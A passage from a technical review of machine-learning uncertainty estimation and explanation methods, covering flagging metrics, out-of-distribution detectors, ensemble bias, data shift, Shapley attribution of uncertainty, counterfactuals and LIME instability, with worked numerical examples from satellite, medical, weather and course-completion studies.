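*Explainability through Uncertainty* (Thuy and Benoit, 2023) summarises such a table with three measures from Condessa and colleagues (2017). The first is accuracy among the unflagged cases, which here is 8,700/9,000, or 96.7%. The second, classification quality, is the share of all cases that are either right and unflagged or wrong and flagged, which is (8,700 + 500)/10,000, or 92%. The third, rejection quality, is the ratio of wrong to right answers among flagged cases divided by the same ratio among all cases. Here it is (500/500)/(800/9,200), or 11.5, while flagging at random would score about 1.

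Flagging nothing would also give a classification quality of 92%, since 9,200 of the answers are right. The measure gives a needless review the same weight as a missed error, though the two are rarely equally bad. Thuy and Benoit note that no cutoff is best for every task, because the choice depends on how serious a mistake would be and how many cases people have time to check.

For the third step, suppose night photographs make up 300 of the 1,000 flagged cases but only 400 of all 10,000 cases. The flag then picks out 75% of night photographs and about 7% of the rest. Among the flagged cases alone, daytime photographs would look like the bigger problem, because there are 700 of them. Some patterns will also appear by chance. A developer who tests 20 irrelevant traits at the usual 5% significance level should expect one false alarm, so it is safer to search for patterns in one half of the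 held-out data and confirm them in the other.

The remedy depends on why the model is uncertain about the night photographs. If ensemble members make different predictions for them, more labelled night photographs should help. If the members all split their probability between the same two species for a dark silhouette, more silhouettes will not help, but a better camera or a recording of the bird's song might. Sending the case to a person helps only if that person has knowledge or information the model lacks. Since systematic error can look like noise, as in the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues, a useful test is to label a few hundred more night photographs, retrain the model and check whether it makes fewer errors on such photographs.

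### Burn scars, floods and landslides

In *SHRUG-FM*, Cohrs, Osika and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a geospatial foundation model, a network that learns general features from satellite images so that developers can adapt it to many tasks. Its pretraining images came from about 250,000 locations around the world. The main task was to outline wildfire scars in 804 images from the United States.

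They computed three signals for each image: how far the image lies from the pretraining images, how far its features lie from those of the pretraining images, and how uncertain the final prediction is. To measure the uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of decoders, which turn features into a map of the scar. All the decoders shared the same pretrained network.

Cohrs and colleagues then divided the scenes into tenths by elevation, by pasture and by river area. Groups of scenes with less familiar features also had less accurate outlines. Both problems were associated with low elevation, little pasture and large rivers, and many of the worst scenes were in the southeastern United States. They suspect that the pretraining images underrepresent such places.

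This gives a developer a useful place to start, but the evidence is still limited. Each tenth of the dataset contains only about 80 images, and averaging within each tenth hides how much individual scenes vary. The poor southeastern scenes also combine all three traits, so the three apparent weaknesses may be a single one. A stronger test would add pretraining images from the region and measure whether the outlines improve.

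The uncertainty flag also missed a set of poor predictions in which the model found no burn scar. The flag used the ensemble's average disagreement within the predicted scar, and an image with no predicted scar has almost nothing to average. Someone using the flag to check fire maps would therefore miss some of the fires that the model had overlooked completely.

A later version of the paper feeds the signals into a small decision tree that predicts failures, and adds tests on floods and landslides. The table gives the failure rate among the half of the test images that each score ranks as most reliable.

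| Score | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 24.4% | 11.0% | 47.1% |
| Epistemic uncertainty (ensemble disagreement) | 13.7% | 10.8% | 41.2% |
| Unfamiliar features | 18.3% | 22.8% | 52.9% |
| Signals combined | 9.0% | 10.7% | 42.5% |

Combining the signals helped a lot for burn scars, hardly at all for floods and not at all for landslides. The combination did best on all three tasks when averaged over all possible cutoffs, but a method with a good average can still do poorly at the cutoff someone actually uses. Ensemble disagreement was the most dependable signal, since the decision tree used it in all 30 runs on every task. For landslides, more than 40% of even the half rated most reliable were failures. That model had only 225 training images, and improving it would be more useful than flagging its failures.

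### Mapping where a model applies

Ecologists often train a model on field samples from a few places and use it to map a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to mark the parts of the map where the model's measured error can be expected to hold. They call these parts the area of applicability.

The method begins with a dissimilarity index for each location $k$:

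$$\mathrm{DI}_k = \frac{\min_i d(k,i)}{\bar d}.$$

Here $d(k,i)$ is the distance between the location and training point $i$, measured in the model's input variables, such as temperature and rainfall, rather than kilometres. The calculation first puts each variable on a common scale and multiplies it by its importance to the model. The divisor $\bar d$ is the average distance between pairs of training points. If the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, the index is 1.07.

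The cutoff comes from cross-validation, in which the developer splits the training data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index of every training point relative to the points outside its part, and use the 95th percentile of these values as the cutoff. The cross-validation error is measured on points at roughly these distances from the training data, so it should also apply to new locations that are no farther away.

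A simulation study tested this on 972 prediction tasks covering Europe. The outcomes were artificial functions of real climate data, so the true value was known everywhere. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On average, its error matched the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability and was considerably higher outside it.

In one of these simulations, with 50 sample points and outcomes between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The dissimilarity index correlated at 0.71 with the size of the true error. The spread among the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, differed in pattern from the true errors. A tree can only predict averages of outcomes in its training data, so the trees may give similar predictions for a climate far outside that data.

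The area of applicability also depends on how the developer measured the error. In another simulation, the sample points lay in 50 tight clusters. Ordinary cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, because most test points had near-identical neighbours in the training data. Leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039. Both figures were roughly right within their own areas of applicability, but the lower one applied to a much smaller part of Europe. A published map of the area should therefore state which error estimate it goes with.

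Meyer and Pebesma point out that their simulated outcomes followed the climate variables closely, so unfamiliar conditions caused most of the error. The index will be a weaker guide in noisier problems. A prediction for a location outside the area may also happen to be accurate.

Later versions changed some details. According to *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for checking spatial models, the version that Meyer and Pebesma published in 2021 sets the cutoff at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Because a single odd training point could make everything near it look familiar, *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the cutoff distance.

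### Rulers and annotations in medical images

The area of applicability is one form of out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. For images, most detectors use either the classifier's output probabilities or its internal features. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) compared 16 detectors, including both types.

They trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without annotations. The unfamiliar test images were 250 photographs with a ruler and 228 scans with annotations. They also edited each of these images by hand, covering the ruler or annotation with pixels from elsewhere in the same image, to compare the classifier's answers with and without it.

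The table shows how well four of the detectors did with one type of network. The numbers are AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 is chance.

| Detector | Finding rulers | Finding wrong answers (skin) | Finding annotations | Finding wrong answers (ultrasound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 49.9 | 64.2 | 56.0 | 66.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (mutual information) | 49.5 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.7 |
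| Mahalanobis distance | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to how much that class varies in that direction. It was much better at finding rulers and annotations, but nearly useless for finding wrong diagnoses in ultrasound scans.

The detectors that use output probabilities could not distinguish photographs with a ruler from those without one. The edited images help explain this, because the ruler made the classifier more confident in some cases. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that a ruler may resemble a pattern associated with one diagnosis in the training data.

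Some diagnoses were correct only when the ruler or annotation was in the image. These would count as successes in a two-by-two table, although they could become errors at a hospital that uses rulers differently. When Anthony and Kamnitsas kept only the predictions with a high class probability, these diagnoses made up a larger share of the remaining predictions on unfamiliar images. Requiring a good score on both class probability and Mahalanobis distance left predictions that were more accurate and less affected by the artefacts, but it also discarded more predictions.

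### Errors that ensemble members share

The 300 unflagged errors in the bird example can have several causes. One is a bias that all members of an ensemble have in common. For a numerical prediction, write the output of member $m$ as $f + b + e_m$, where $f$ is the truth, $b$ is the shared bias and $e_m$ is the member's own random deviation, with variance $v$. The expected squared error of the average of $M$ independent members is

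$$b^2 + \frac{v}{M}.$$

The disagreement between members estimates only $v$. If every member is about 3 degrees too warm and the members vary around their mean by about half a degree, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is half a degree, but the ensemble's error is about 3 degrees. Adding members shrinks the second term but leaves the bias unchanged.

Members of a deep ensemble usually share training data, labels, input variables and network design, and any of these can introduce a bias. In the burn scar study they also shared a pretrained network, so if that network discards a detail, no decoder can recover it. A language model can similarly give the same wrong answer in every sample.

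Defenders of ensembles can reply that disagreement between members is still among the best warnings, and its record on burn scars supports them. Developers can also make the members more diverse by using different designs, pretrained networks or sources of data. This helps with biases that come from one design or dataset, but not with a mistake present in all the labels.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

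Feature collapse occurs when a network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same features as familiar ones. For example, if ear shape is enough to tell cats from dogs in the training photographs, the network may give a fox almost the same features as a cat.

Detectors can also miss an unusual object that does change the features. Suppose the training images vary widely along one feature, with a standard deviation of 10, and very little along another, with a standard deviation of 1. An image 10 units from average on the first feature has an ordinary Mahalanobis distance of 1, while an image only 4 units from average on the second has an extreme distance of 4. A detector can therefore miss an odd object if the object shifts the features in a direction that already varies a lot.

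Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this when they tested 40 detectors in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Most detectors were likewise worse at finding objects whose colour differed from that of the part of the image the classifier needed for its task. On images of reddish skin lesions, detectors found red ink more easily than black, green or purple ink. One would normally expect the opposite, since black ink looks less like skin.

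The drop averaged 7.1 AUROC points for detectors that use internal features and 1.5 points for those that use output probabilities. The missed images also mattered, because the classifier was about 20 points less accurate on images with purple ink and 9 points less accurate on those with black ink.

The images with red ink might have differed in some other way, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the colour charts that appear in some skin photographs and left the rest of each image unchanged. Most detectors again did worse on the colours unlike skin. They also trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones, but this reversed after they darkened the hearts and retrained the classifiers. This is strong evidence that the features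 a classifier learns affect what the detector can find.

Changes in ink colour tended to shift the features along directions that already vary a lot, though the correlation was moderate (0.47). Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. But finding those directions required images of artefacts in different colours, so the repair works best for a weakness the developer already knows about. Randomly varying the colours of the training images gave mixed results.

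### Misspecification

If all the models in an ensemble make the same false assumption, their predictions will get closer together as the data grow. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and every model fits a straight line. With plenty of evenly spread data, all the lines approach $x - 1/6$, which predicts −0.17 at $x = 0$, where the truth is 0. Going from 100 to 10,000 data points cuts the random variation between lines by a factor of ten, but the error at $x = 0$ stays the same.

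A model that also estimates a constant noise level will treat the misfit as noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Its uncertainty estimate is then the same everywhere, even though the error at both ends is more than twice that size, so flagging the most uncertain cases cannot reveal the problem. Plotting the errors against $x$ shows that the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, a regular pattern that random noise would not produce.

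### Shift

Confident errors also become more common when the data change. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested this, partly by distorting images with effects such as blur. Models calibrated on ordinary held-out data did not stay calibrated as the distortion increased. Methods that average over several models, such as deep ensembles, stayed better calibrated than most.

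Artificial blur only roughly imitates the changes a model encounters in use. Thuy and Benoit studied a natural shift instead, using records from online courses. They trained networks on 2,000 students in an introductory programming course at MIT to predict who would earn a certificate. They then tested the networks on other students from the same course, on the next semester's students, and on students in a Harvard course about ancient Greek heroes.

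| Test data | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same course, same semester | 88.2% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Same course, next semester | 63.9% | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| Greek heroes course | 27.9% | 45.1% | 31.0% |

The single network became more confident as its accuracy fell. On the Greek heroes course, it usually predicted the outcome that applied to only 28% of students, and many of its predictions had an uncertainty of zero. The dropout network and the ensemble both became less certain, and this rise in uncertainty served as a warning.

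That warning was of limited use for picking out good predictions, because the ensemble reached 95% accuracy on the Greek heroes course only after discarding the most uncertain 95% of students. A sensible response would be to stop using the model for that course. The result also comes from only one pair of courses, and a programming course is predictably a poor guide to a literature course. The next-semester result is more useful, because a developer could easily have assumed that nothing important had changed.

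Some shifts leave a model's inputs looking normal. Thuy and Benoit give the example of a model that predicts demand for a product when a competitor changes its prices. If the model's inputs do not include the competitor's prices, the inputs may look the same as the day before while sales fall. No measure of familiarity or disagreement can detect this shift until the new sales figures arrive. Extreme events are also a hard case, such as a cyclone stronger than any in a weather model's training data.

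### Can a model tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart?

Choosing a remedy by the kind of uncertainty works only if the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differ. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi et al., 2024) compared a wide range of methods on photographs and found that these estimates, though meant to be separate, largely rise and fall together. If both are high for the same images, they cannot be used to tell whether more data would help.

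The arithmetic of classification partly explains this. Suppose two ensemble members give a yes-or-no question scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which correspond to probabilities of 62% and 38%. The entropy formula gives 0.96 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.044 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If the scores are instead 4.5 and 3.5, the probabilities are 99% and 97%, and the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties fall to 0.14 and 0.003 bits. The scores differ by 1 in both cases, but both kinds of uncertainty are much higher when the probabilities are near 50%.

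In the ruler study, too, the epistemic part added practically nothing to the total. With Monte Carlo dropout, total entropy and mutual information never differed by more than 0.1 AUROC points, whether the task was to find unfamiliar images or wrong answers.

Other results are more favourable to splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. On the Greek heroes course, epistemic uncertainty rose sharply for the ensemble and the dropout network while aleatoric uncertainty fell. In the satellite tests, the two estimates performed almost identically for floods, but epistemic uncertainty was far better for burn scars. The split may therefore work better for detecting a large change in the data than for sorting individual cases within familiar data. A developer can also take the two estimates from different sources, as DDU does.

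Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a model sees more data, but Manchingal and colleagues cite work showing that many of the loss functions used to train evidential networks do not make it shrink. A developer who collects more data because the uncertainty estimate is high may find that the estimate stays high even though the model has improved.

Evidential scores can still be useful for deciding which cases to check first, even if they are a poor measure of how much data is missing. They ranked first for ordering images by regret in the comparison by Paplhám and colleagues. In an example from Manchingal and colleagues, a standard network labels a photograph of a pug as a swing with 95% confidence, while their own network, which outputs sets of probabilities, labels it as an Arctic fox with 33% confidence. Lower confidence in a wrong answer is an improvement, but two hand-picked images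 are weak evidence, and such a network can still learn a bias from its training data.

### How to find confident errors

Checking a random sample of unflagged cases is the most direct way to find errors that the flag misses. In the bird example, 3.3% of unflagged answers are wrong, so a sample of 600 should contain about 20 errors, give or take 4, compared with about 300 in a sample of 600 flagged answers. Random checks are therefore a slow way to collect errors, but without them a developer whose model is already in use cannot tell how many the flag misses. If people review only flagged cases, the cases that the model gets confidently wrong also never enter the new training data.

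Developers should also compare error rates across groups for all predictions, not only the uncertain ones. If young gulls make up 2% of the photographs but account for 90 of the 300 unflagged errors, the model has a weakness that its uncertainty score does not show. To find groups that nobody thought to list, developers can train a second model to predict the first model's errors from the inputs, as in the test that Rabanser and Papernot describe.

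Editing the input can expose answers that are right for the wrong reason. If removing a ruler from a medical image changes the diagnosis, the classifier was relying on the ruler, even if it was confident. Comparing the model with one that uses different data or a different instrument can reveal biases shared by all members of an ordinary ensemble. For example, a radar image may show a flood that clouds hide from an optical camera.

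Only new outcomes can reveal a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and they may come late. In the online courses, nobody knows who has earned a certificate until after the final exam, so checking predictions against real results can improve the predictions only for the next class.

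## Explaining why a model is uncertain

Grouping uncertain cases by a shared trait, like the night photographs in the bird example, shows where a model is unsure on average. To find out why it is unsure about one photograph, a developer needs an explanation of that prediction. Most explanation methods explain only the prediction, but several can also explain its uncertainty. Explanations are also uncertain, because the same method can rank the same inputs differently between runs or between equally accurate models. Seuss (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability*, complained that researchers had never combined the two fields, and called for systems that report how certain a decision is and where the uncertainty comes from.

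### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In machine learning the players are the input variables, also called features, and the payoff is usually the prediction. The calculation reveals the features one at a time in a random order, records how much each one changes the payoff, and averages over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the payoff when only the features in the group $S$ are known, feature $j$ out of $d$ features receives

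$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. The values add up to the difference between the payoff with all features known and the payoff with none known. An exact calculation requires the payoff for every group of features. There are 2,048 groups for 11 features and about a million billion for 50, so most software approximates the values.

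In SHAP, the most common version, $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction given the known features. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one variable sets the mean of the outcome and another sets its spread. Because the average prediction doesn't reflect the spread, SHAP gives all the credit to the first variable, although the second determines how wide the range around the prediction should be.

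Suppose a model predicts delivery times from distance and weather. In calm weather, short trips take 20 minutes on average and long trips take 40, both with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. A storm adds 2 minutes to the average and raises the standard deviation to 10 minutes. Half of all trips are long, half take place in a storm, and distance and weather are unrelated. The table shows three kinds of Shapley value for a long trip in a storm.

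| Known features | Expected time (minutes) | Average of the model's variances | Variance of the delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 52 | 153 |
| Distance | 41 | 52 | 53 |
| Weather | 32 | 100 | 200 |
| Both | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley value of distance | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| Shapley value of weather | 1 | 48 | 47 |

With two features there are only two orders, so the weather's value in the middle column is $\tfrac12(100-52)+\tfrac12(100-52)=48$. The storm hardly changes the predicted time, but it accounts for all of the extra variance.

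The last two columns both attribute variance, but they give very different values for distance. The middle column explains why the model's variance for this trip, 100, is above its average of 52, and distance does not contribute to that difference. The last column starts from the uncertainty of someone who knows nothing about the trip. Learning the distance removes much of that person's uncertainty about the delivery time, so distance gets a large negative value. A developer who wants to know why the model is less sure of this trip than of others needs the middle column.

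Watson and colleagues define both versions with entropy instead of variance. In the version that matches the middle column, the storm adds 1.16 bits and distance again adds nothing. The version that matches the last column strictly requires a new uncertainty estimate for every group of features. This is impractical for large datasets, so they use a single estimator. If that estimator is an ensemble, a developer can attribute the aleatoric and epistemic parts separately.

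They also describe a payoff that measures how far the features move the whole predictive distribution, which can give very different results from the entropy payoff. Say it rains on 10% of days, and today's readings raise the forecast to 90%. The entropy is 0.47 bits before and after, so the features' entropy values add up to zero even though the forecast has reversed. Under the payoff based on the whole distribution (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), their values add up to 2.54 bits. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), which extends the entropy approach to models with several outputs, makes the general point that each payoff answers a different question.

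Unlike attributing a model's errors, attributing its uncertainty does not require knowing the outcomes. Watson and colleagues mention online advertising, where an advert shown today may lead to a purchase next week. If the audience changes and uncertainty rises, a developer can see which feature is responsible before the sales figures arrive. However, attribution only divides up the uncertainty the model reports, so it cannot reveal a mistake that all members of an ensemble share.

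### Disagreement over pairs of features

A Shapley value gives each feature one number, which can hide how features act together. Second-order attribution, proposed by Bley and co-authors, also assigns uncertainty to pairs of features. The underlying algebra is short. If each ensemble member's prediction is a common baseline plus an amount $a_j$ for every feature $j$, the variance between the members' predictions is

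$$\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\sum_j a_j\Bigr) = \sum_j \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(a_j, a_k),$$

where the variances and covariances run over the members.

Two ensemble members might both start from an average gust of 10 m/s. The first adds 6 for the surface wind, subtracts 4 for the terrain, and predicts 12. The second makes no adjustments and predicts 10. The variance of the predictions is 1, which is the sum of 9 from the surface wind, 4 from the terrain, and −12 from the covariance term for the pair. The members produce similar forecasts but reach them in very different ways, and a list with one number per feature would not show this.

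### Wind gusts and cyclone tracks

Jahan, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Wind Gust Predictions in the Northeast US*, looked for the sources of uncertainty in forecasts for 61 storms between 2017 and 2021. They trained an evidential network on eleven variables from a physics-based weather model, including wind speed at several heights, terrain height and how fast the air cools with altitude. They tested it on the 11 most recent storms.

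Their two explanation methods are simpler than Shapley values. Permutation importance shuffles one variable's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model does. Partial dependence sets one variable to the same value in every case, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for 100 values across the variable's range.

Jahan and colleagues found that wind speeds, terrain height and friction velocity (a measure of the wind's drag on the ground) mattered most both to the predicted gusts and to how well the stated uncertainty tracked the actual errors. Uncertainty also rose most along these variables, although the researchers had expected it to be higher for less informative ones. As the surface wind got stronger, uncertainty stayed flat at first and then rose sharply to physically impossible values. It also rose as the air became unstable.

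Maps of the test storms similarly showed that, in most hours, uncertainty was greatest in about the same place as the strongest surface wind, and the two peaked at the same time. The White Mountains in New Hampshire and the Catskills in New York had high uncertainty in all but one of the 11 storms. Uncertainty was also high in some places with weak predicted gusts, mostly where the predictions changed sharply over short distances.

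Uncertainty plausibly grows with storm intensity, since strong gusts are rare in the training data and epistemic uncertainty was about three times as large as aleatoric uncertainty. The steep rise in the partial dependence curve is weaker evidence, because the method sets the surface wind to a storm-level value even when the wind higher up is calm. Such weather does not occur, and a network should be uncertain about it. Jahan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes independent variables and that theirs are not all independent.

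The check on the uncertainty estimates also leaves out the cases of most interest, the 5% of predictions with the highest uncertainty, because their very wide ranges would have inflated the result. For the remaining predictions, the 95% ranges contained at least 95% of the observed gusts at 179 of 266 weather stations.

The explanations describe the network's behavior, which does not always match the wind's. The network predicted weaker gusts on higher ground, where one would expect stronger ones. Jahan and colleagues think this is because few high-altitude stations in the data recorded strong gusts. The curve is therefore misleading about mountain wind, but it helps diagnose the model because it points to a shortage of training data from exposed mountain sites.

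*Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (2025) applied SHAP to the spread that a network predicted for errors in storm tracks. Predicted uncertainty was lower for stronger storms and higher for faster-moving ones. A position farther east raised the uncertainty in the Atlantic but lowered it in the eastern and central Pacific. Longitude is probably standing in for distance from land, which increases towards the east in the Atlantic and towards the west in the Pacific. Someone who saw only the Atlantic result could easily have mistaken it for a physical effect of longitude itself.

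### Counterfactuals and concepts

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different result, such as "if your income were 10% higher, your loan would be approved". It can also explain uncertainty. Seuss gives the example of an emotion recognition system that has only 30% confidence that a person is sad, because something covers the mouth. The explanation could add that the system would have had 80% confidence that the person was happy if the mouth had been visible.

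CLUE, a method by Antorán and colleagues, looks for such changes automatically by searching for an input that is as similar as possible to the original but leaves the model with little uncertainty. It searches with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs into short codes and rebuilds them, so that the results look like training examples. An unrestricted search could end at a meaningless pattern of pixels that the model happens to be sure about. For a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, CLUE might close the gap at the top to make a clear 9. The difference between the two images shows which strokes made the digit ambiguous. It does not show that the writer meant a 9, because a clear 4 may be just as close to the original.

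People often find it easier to think about photographs in terms of concepts than pixels. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's internal features that corresponds to a concept people can name, and researchers have used such vectors to measure how much the prediction "zebra" depends on stripes. Conceptualizing Uncertainty, a 2025 paper, explains uncertainty in terms of concepts. Such an explanation could attribute a classifier's uncertainty about a street scene to fog, which no single pixel could reveal. But it can only cover concepts that correspond to a direction in the network, and as with probes on language models, a direction that correlates with uncertainty may not be its cause.

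### Building counterfactuals on uncertainty

CLUE uses counterfactuals to explain uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) instead proposes using uncertainty to improve counterfactuals for ordinary predictions. The standard method picks the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. This often yields inputs that are unrealistic or only just cross the boundary between classes. To prevent this, researchers have added many further requirements, each with its own formula.

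Sokol and colleagues replace many of these formulas with the two kinds of uncertainty. Low epistemic uncertainty should mean the suggested input lies near real data and is therefore plausible. Low aleatoric uncertainty should mean it lies where the classes do not overlap, so it is a clear example of the desired class. Their search first raises the probability of the desired class while keeping epistemic uncertainty low in the surrounding area. Once that probability passes 50%, the search also reduces aleatoric uncertainty.

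They tested two versions on nine datasets, using ensembles of 20 small networks, and compared them with CLUE and three other methods. The version based on uncertainty alone did best overall at reaching the desired class and at producing clear examples of it, but its suggestions were far from the original input, changed many features, and varied a lot between similar cases. The suggestions also scored poorly on plausibility, which epistemic uncertainty was supposed to guarantee. Adding an ordinary distance measure fixed most of these problems and made the method competitive with the others, though it became somewhat worse at reaching the desired class and producing clear examples.

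The low plausibility score is partly due to the test, which measures plausibility by distance to the nearest real example. A method that ignores distance will tend to score poorly on it. A second result is harder to attribute to the test. When Sokol and colleagues tested each requirement separately, the requirements based only on epistemic uncertainty produced somewhat clearer examples than those that included aleatoric uncertainty, although aleatoric uncertainty was meant to govern clarity. They acknowledge that the clarity measure has flaws too. Overall, the experiments support using uncertainty as one part of a method for generating counterfactuals, but not yet as its main basis.

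The proposal also needs good uncertainty estimates. Sokol and colleagues point out that a linear classifier becomes more certain the farther an input is from the boundary, even where there are no data. A search for low uncertainty would then lead to regions with no data. They accept that reliable estimates are sometimes impossible to obtain, and argue for simple, transparent models whose assumptions are easier to check.

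### When explanations change

LIME explains a single prediction by approximating the model near one input. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to closer copies. It uses the size of each coefficient as the importance of that feature. Because LIME creates the copies at random, a second run gives different coefficients. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, cites work by Slack and colleagues in which the order of the most important features changed considerably with the random noise and the number of copies.

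For example, suppose the true coefficients of two features are 0.50 and 0.45, and LIME's random copies give each estimate an independent standard error of 0.10. LIME will then rank them in the wrong order in about 36% of runs. With 25 times as many copies, the standard error drops to 0.02 and the ranking is wrong in about 4% of runs.

BayesLIME, also by Slack and colleagues, gives a distribution for each coefficient instead of a single number. In the example, the 95% ranges would be roughly 0.30 to 0.70 and 0.25 to 0.65. They overlap almost completely, so a user can see that either coefficient could be the larger one and can ask for more copies. More copies will not help if training could just as easily have produced a different model.

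A confident prediction can still have an arbitrary explanation. For example, two equally accurate gust models could be trained on the same data, in which the wind at the surface and the wind a kilometre up nearly always rise and fall together. One model uses only the surface wind and the other only the upper wind. On a day when both winds are 3 m/s above average, both models predict a gust 6 m/s above average. An explanation of the first model attributes all 6 m/s to the surface wind, while an explanation of the second attributes all 6 m/s to the upper wind. Sokol and colleagues call this model multiplicity. An ensemble of the two models would show no epistemic uncertainty for that day, because their predictions are the same.

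Even for a single model, the attribution depends on how the method fills in the unknown features. If the method uses the fact that the two winds move together, knowing either one reveals the other, so SHAP gives each wind an attribution of 3, even though the model never uses one of them. If the method varies the winds independently, it credits only the wind that the model uses, but it has to run the model on weather that never occurs. Attribution therefore shows what a model uses only under the second approach.

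Sokol and colleagues criticise earlier definitions of explanation uncertainty for mixing up changes in the model with randomness in the explanation method. A developer can separate the two effects by running the method several times on one model, then running it with the same random seed on several equally accurate models.

### Letting the kind of uncertainty choose the explanation

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose a rule for deciding what to show a user:

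1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the usual explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training data for this case.
2. If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual.
3. If both are low, show the importance of each feature.

The reasoning behind the second step is that high aleatoric uncertainty occurs where classes overlap, so an example of another class should be close by. Where classes are well separated, small changes in the input should barely affect each feature's importance, which makes a ranking of features more stable.

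Zhu and colleagues tested on ten datasets whether aleatoric uncertainty is higher for inputs closer to their counterfactual, which they took to be the nearest training example with a different label. If it is, the rank correlation between distance and uncertainty should be negative. When they estimated uncertainty from an input's nearest neighbours, the correlation was between −0.45 and −0.89 on every dataset. But this method makes a negative correlation likely, because its estimate is high when nearby examples have different labels, which almost guarantees a nearby counterfactual. When they used the entropy formula with a random forest, half of the correlations were within 0.15 of zero, and two of the ten were positive.

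The results for feature importance were also mixed. SHAP values tended to be less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high. But with the nearest-neighbour estimate, the correlation was reversed on three datasets. After Zhu and colleagues excluded the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, it was reversed on only one. With the random forest, excluding those cases weakened the correlation on some datasets, for instance from 0.56 to 0.17 on a dataset of iris flowers.

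The rule also conflicts with the advice of Sokol and colleagues, who want a counterfactual to lie where the classes do not overlap. When a case is in a mixed region, the nearest example of another class is usually in that region too. That example is easy to reach but may be noise, so a loan applicant who copies a similar applicant who was barely approved could still be turned down.

The best supported part of the rule is withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high, at least in the clearest cases. In a dataset of glass samples, the sample with the highest epistemic uncertainty was an outlier, and the two features SHAP ranked highest did not describe it well. In a dataset of handwritten digits, the counterfactual for the image with the highest uncertainty was meaningless. But these are single, extreme examples, and the two gust models show that an explanation can be untrustworthy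 even when epistemic uncertainty is low.

### False authority

Another reason to withhold some explanations is that, as Cresswell warns, explaining a very uncertain prediction can give users false confidence and lead them to rely on it. LIME and similar methods explain only the predicted answer, so they give the same kind of list of reasons for a highly uncertain diagnosis as for a nearly certain one. Showing the uncertainty next to the explanation could help, but not when the model is confidently wrong, because the user would then see high confidence and a list of reasons for a wrong answer.

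An explanation can also make people more critical, for instance by showing a doctor that a model based a confident skin diagnosis on a ruler in the photograph. Experiments with users are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

The user studies that these papers cite address related questions. Seuss cites two, Binns and colleagues (2018) and Dodge and colleagues (2019), in which people preferred counterfactuals to explanations based on similar past cases. Both examined how fair people judged algorithmic decisions to be, and people can prefer an explanation without being any better at spotting errors. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that users' own uncertainty affects how they understand explanations. Cresswell cites evidence that people do tasks more accurately when a model gives them a shorter list of possible answers, but such a list shows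 uncertainty without explaining it.

A direct test would show people right and wrong predictions, some confident and some uncertain, with an explanation, an uncertainty estimate, both or neither. It would measure how often people accept the wrong predictions in each condition, separately for confident and uncertain ones.

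## Why ordinary uncertainty estimates fail for rare extremes

The methods described so far all need past cases, either to fit a model or to measure its errors. For a flood that comes once a century, there may be one past case or none. This shortage causes many of the failures for extremes, but some common loss functions and output distributions would understate extremes even with unlimited data.

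### Too few events

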